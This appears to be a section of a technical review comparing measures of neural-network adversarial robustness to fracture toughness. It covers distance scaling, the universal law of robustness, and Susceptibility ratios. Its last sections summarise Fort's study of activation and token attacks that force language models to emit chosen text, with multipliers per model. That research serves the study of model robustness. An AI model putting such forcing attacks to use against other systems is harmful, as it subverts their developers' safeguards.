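|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | d | √d | 1/√d |
| ℓ2 | √d | 1 | 1/√d |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1/√d | 1/√d |

De Palma and colleagues proved that the distance is at least of order 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. They call this scaling universal because concentration arguments give an upper limit of the same order for classifiers that make some errors. They tested it on 200 random networks for each input size, with 10 random images per network. From about 100 input values upwards, the median distances closely matched the prediction.

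The theorem predicts how the distance scales much better than it predicts the distance itself. For a random image of CIFAR-10 size with an ℓ2 length of 32, and a network that keeps the image at full resolution until its last layers, the theorem guarantees an ℓ1 distance of only about 0.025 with 90 per cent probability. This is about six brightness steps in a single pixel value. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constant is not sharp.

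De Palma and colleagues also trained networks of the same design to separate odd from even MNIST digits and to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. On MNIST, the minimum adversarial distances were close to those of random networks. On CIFAR-10, they were roughly a third as large. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks relied on noise-like patterns, since these networks were 16.3 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images.

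Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbation distances with DeepFool, and the scaling explains much of the difference between datasets. Multiplying their relative distance ρ_adv by √d removes the predicted effect of dimension. The table assumes 224 × 224 pixels for ImageNet.

| Network | Images | ρ_adv | ρ_adv × √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 5.6 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 3.1 |
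| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 1.3 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 1.7 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 1.0 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.7 |

The largest ρ_adv is about 100 times the smallest, but the correction reduces this ratio to less than 8. Among the four networks for colour photographs, the ratio falls from 16 to just over 2. The sample is small, with only six networks, and all of them had ordinary training. Adversarial training increases the distance without changing d, so the corrected value still depends on how a network is trained.

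Counting pixel values can also overstate the dimension. The scaling predicts that repeating every pixel of an MNIST digit in a 2 × 2 block halves the relative distance, but Shafahi and colleagues found no such change in adversarially trained networks. The relevant dimension for trained networks is probably closer to the number of ways the images vary, which is hard to measure.

### The price of a smooth fit

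Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness, published in 2021, concerns the Lipschitz constant, the closest counterpart of K_IC. It applies to a network with p adjustable weights that fits n training examples, each with d input values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. If the network's mean squared error is below the noise level by ε, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy

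L ≳ ε √(nd/p)

where the symbol ≳ leaves out a constant and a logarithmic factor. Fitting the examples takes roughly n weights, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The law makes several assumptions, which Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, sets out. The labels must contain some noise, the examples must be independent, and the weights must be bounded and affect the output smoothly. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function f with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on them:

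P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

for some constant c. Normally distributed inputs of typical length 1 satisfy this with c = 1, and so do evenly spread points on a sphere, with a similar constant.

The proof compares the chance that one function fits the noise with the number of functions a network can represent. On such data, a function with Lipschitz constant L usually differs from its average by only about L/√d. The chance that one fixed function fits the noise in n labels well enough is therefore about exp(−nε²d/L²), ignoring constants. A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p sufficiently different functions, so at least one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nε²d/L². Solving for L gives the law.

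CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, √(nd/p) is 3.7. It would be 55 for a network with 50,000 weights and 1 for one with 154 million.

These values cannot be used as predictions for CIFAR-10, because its labels contain little noise and ε cannot exceed the noise level. If 1 per cent of labels in a two-class task were flipped at random, the noise level would be 0.04 and the bound for the ResNet-18 would be at most 0.15. The explicit constant in Peter's version reduces this bound by a further factor of 512. Peter's theorem also requires nε² to be at least 4,096 log(16/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε would have to be at least 0.69, and the noise level cannot exceed 1. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so a better proof might make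 the bound more useful.

### Extensions and limits of the law

Researchers have since weakened most of the assumptions. Peter proves that the rate √(nd/p) still holds for inputs that concentrate less strongly, for networks with several outputs, and for examples that depend on one another in a chain. For inputs from several different sources, the constant c becomes the average over the sources rather than the worst value.

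An earlier version of the law was a conjecture that two-layer networks with m units have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), whatever the size of their weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it up to a logarithmic factor for ReLUs and other piecewise-linear units. The proof also shows that the bound depends on the number of distinct places where the function's slope changes, so redundant units do not lower it. With three layers, the law does need a limit on the size of the weights.

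The isoperimetry assumption is harder to drop. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes it, but the rate for networks with bounded weights then falls to ε√(n/p), according to Peter. Without the factor d, the square root for the ResNet-18 drops from 3.7 to 0.07. If images satisfy isoperimetry only within a small set of directions, d should be the number of those directions. With 30 directions, nd would be 1.5 million, and the ResNet-18 would already have more than enough weights.

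The law is also awkward for classifiers, because L depends on the scale of the scores and the boundary does not. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore restate it for the average ℓ2 distance to the boundary. If a two-class network's training error is below the lowest error rate that any network of its kind can achieve on new data, its average distance is at most of order

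√(p/(nd))

for p of at least n. They prove this for a finite set of classifiers, with p as the logarithm of their number, which is roughly the number of weights. When p = n, the limit is 1/√d, the same scaling as for random networks. A network with more weights is allowed a larger distance.

To see whether networks use this freedom, von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99 per cent of the training images correctly. They estimated each distance by strengthening an attack until the network's decision changed. For fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, average distance and test accuracy both grew with width and then levelled off. The levelling off in distance is plausible because even the best possible classifier has a finite average distance. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) reports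 a related pattern, in which ResNets and fully connected networks with higher robust accuracy had lower estimated Lipschitz constants.

The law still sets only a limit on robustness, like Griffith's theoretical strength for glass, which ordinary rods fell far below. The limit is the same for all five CIFAR-10 networks of Risse and colleagues, although the networks differ widely in robustness. Peter also cites a result that networks with fixed random features remain fragile however many weights they have, at least by the measure of sensitivity used there. The law describes how many weights smoothness requires, but whether a particular network is smooth has to be measured separately.

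### Predicting robustness from the training budget

The scaling laws that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 come closer to predicting the robust accuracy a network will achieve. They fitted formulas that give this accuracy for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images in it. They predicted from these formulas that accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 would level off near 90 per cent, about the same as their estimate for people.

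Formulas like these are useful because a developer can apply them before training, much as a metallurgist estimates toughness from an alloy's composition and heat treatment. But they predict accuracy at only one ε, in one norm and on one dataset. The robustness curves of different networks can cross, so a formula fitted at ε = 8/255 may not rank networks correctly at 4/255.

### An average slope

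Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, measured a quantity that hardly changed between networks of very different depth. The susceptibility ratio is the change in a network's scores divided by the size of the adversarial perturbation that caused it:

ψ = |h(x + δ) − h(x)| / |δ|

where h(x) is the list of scores and |·| is the root mean square of a list. Kent averaged the ratio over many images and perturbation sizes. It stayed fairly stable when the size of the perturbation changed by three orders of magnitude.

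For five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, all trained on photographs of food by the same recipe, the ratio lay between 781 and 893. Plain convolutional networks varied much more:

| Layers | Lowest ratio for four widths | Highest ratio for four widths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 577 | 610 |
| 4 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 2,537 |
| 16 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 2,988 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 2,046 | 3,103 |

The ratio therefore depends on the network's design, as a counterpart of toughness should, and it is also correlated with actual failures. At a perturbation size of 0.01, its correlation with accuracy under attack was −0.91. The plain two-layer network, which had a ratio of 579, lost accuracy under attack in much the same way as the ResNets.

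A tester can also use the ratio to estimate distances. Suppose the two highest of a network's five scores are 2.1 and 0.6. They become equal when both reach 1.35, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.47 across the five scores. With a ratio of 25, the estimated distance is 0.47/25, or about 0.019. This estimate replaces the steepest slope in the bound Δ(x) ≥ m(x)/L_m with an average slope, so it is not a guaranteed bound, and Kent warns that it substantially overestimates the certified radius.

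The ratio depends partly on dimension, because a root mean square divides by the number of values and an image has far more values than the 101 food-class scores. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, this difference alone multiplies the ratio by 39, and the ordinary ℓ2 slope of the ResNets is only 20 to 23. Like the Lipschitz constant, the ratio also depends on the scale of the scores. The agreement between the ResNets may therefore depend on their shared training recipe, which probably kept their scores on a similar scale.

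### Would a second training run give the same value?

If a training recipe is the counterpart of a material, the most direct test is to repeat the training with different random seeds and compare the spread of the robustness curves with the 7 per cent spread in K_IC measurements between laboratories. The existing evidence is only indirect.

Before training, the distance at a given input can vary widely from one random network to another. De Palma and colleagues derived an upper bound on the probability that the boundary lies within a distance r of the input, and this bound is proportional to r. If the probability itself is also proportional to r, one random network in twenty has its boundary closer than a tenth of the median distance. In ferritic steel, whose scatter is considered large, one specimen in twenty breaks below 62 per cent of the median toughness. De Palma and colleagues also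 found that the probability was proportional to distance across random images in trained networks. For training and test images, this proportionality failed at the smallest distances because the networks were confident about most of those images.

Every training run fits the same examples, which should make the resulting networks more alike. Kent's table supports this for the average slope. The four networks in each row had different widths and were trained separately, yet with two layers their ratios differed by only 6 per cent. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to be much larger than that, unless the effect of width happened to cancel it. With 64 layers the ratios differed by 52 per cent, and the table cannot show how much of this was due to chance. Even if the average slopes agree closely, the distances at individual images may not.

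### Attack resistance in language models

The strongest claim that such a quantity is constant comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed a model's internal activations instead of its input text, which avoided the problem of measuring distances between texts. A language model first converts each token into a list of d numbers. Fort searched for a perturbation to the lists for the first a tokens of a text that would make the model continue with t specific tokens chosen at random.

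Short continuations were easy to force and long ones impossible. Fort defined t_max as the length at which half the attempts succeeded, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of tokens under the attacker's control:

t_max = κa

The constant κ, called the attack multiplier, is specific to the model. For one model with 1.4 billion weights it was about 120, so changing the activations of a single token could dictate about 120 tokens of output. In tests on a smaller model, the attack hardly weakened when up to 100 tokens separated the attacked token from the output. With 2,000 tokens in between, one attacked token still dictated about 8 tokens of output.

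Fort extended the law to attackers who control only a fraction f of the numbers in each list, or who need one perturbation to work on N texts at once:

t_max = κfa/N

On the model with 1.4 billion weights, 12 combinations of a, f and N fell on the same line. A tester can therefore measure κ with one kind of attack and predict the result of another. If κ is 24, an attacker who controls half the numbers for three tokens should be able to dictate about 36 tokens.

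To compare models, Fort converted κ into bits. If each number is stored with b bits, one token's activations contain db bits. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits. The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits the attacker needs for each bit of output:

χ = db / (κ log₂V)

The smallest model in EleutherAI's open Pythia family has d = 512, b = 16, V = 50,304 and κ = 24.2. The attacker controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits and determines 24.2 × log₂(50,304) ≈ 24.2 × 15.6 ≈ 378 bits, so χ ≈ 8,192 / 378 ≈ 21.7.

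| Model | Weights | d | κ | d/κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
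| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 | 26.8 |

Fort's summary gives a range of about 16 to 25 for χ across models of all these sizes, and elsewhere the paper gives the same range for d/κ. The two quantities nearly coincide only because each activation value was stored in 16 bits and choosing a token took 15.6 bits, which makes χ equal to 1.02 times d/κ. Storing the same activations in 32 bits would double χ by definition without making the attack harder. The ratio d/κ would not change, so it is the better candidate for a constant.

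The range of 16 to 25 also fits only the Pythia models, and it fits them only roughly. Across all eight models, d/κ runs from 14.6 to 47.9, a factor of more than three. The stated measurement errors are between 2 and 9 per cent, so most of this variation is real. Even within the Pythia family, the highest value exceeds the lowest by 67 per cent, about as much as changing the heat treatment altered the toughness of 4340 steel.

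### What attack resistance measures

Some of the regularity follows from counting. An attacker who controls a certain number of bits can select at most that many bits of output, so χ cannot be less than 1 for any model. This limit grows in proportion to d, a and f, as the measured t_max does. In the experiment, the attacks reached between 2 and 7 per cent of the limit, and this share did not obviously depend on model size.

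Counting bits also roughly predicts how the multiplier changes between two very different attacks. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort searched for replacement tokens instead of changing activations. A token carries only 15.6 bits, compared with 8,192 for its activations, so the theory predicted a multiplier of 0.046. The measured value was 0.12, meaning the attacker had to replace about eight tokens to dictate one. The prediction was too low by a factor of 2.6, which is small compared with the 200-fold difference between the multipliers for activation and token attacks. The search fixed one token at a time, and a more thorough one would probably have raised the measured value further above the prediction.

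The part of χ that differs between models appears to depend on training. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same architecture and differ mainly in their training data, but χ is 49.0 for one and 26.8 for the other. This part of χ behaves like a property of the trained network, as toughness is a property of a heat-treated steel.

Attack resistance (χ) depends on how many numbers the attacker can change, not on how far they must change, so it is not a distance. Two models could both have a χ of 20 even if one needed only tiny changes and the other enormous ones. Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation and left limited perturbations for further work. The definition of failure also differs, because the attacker must make the model produce a random string exactly. That is far harder than getting a harmful answer in any wording, so a high χ does not mean that a model is safe.

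The value of χ also depends on the search, which ran for 300 steps in the standard test. A better search could raise κ and lower χ, just as better attacks lower a measured distance.

None of the eight models had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and all are small by current standards. Fort expected adversarial training to change χ. Measuring χ in one model before and after safety training would show whether it changes with the kind of robustness that developers try to improve.
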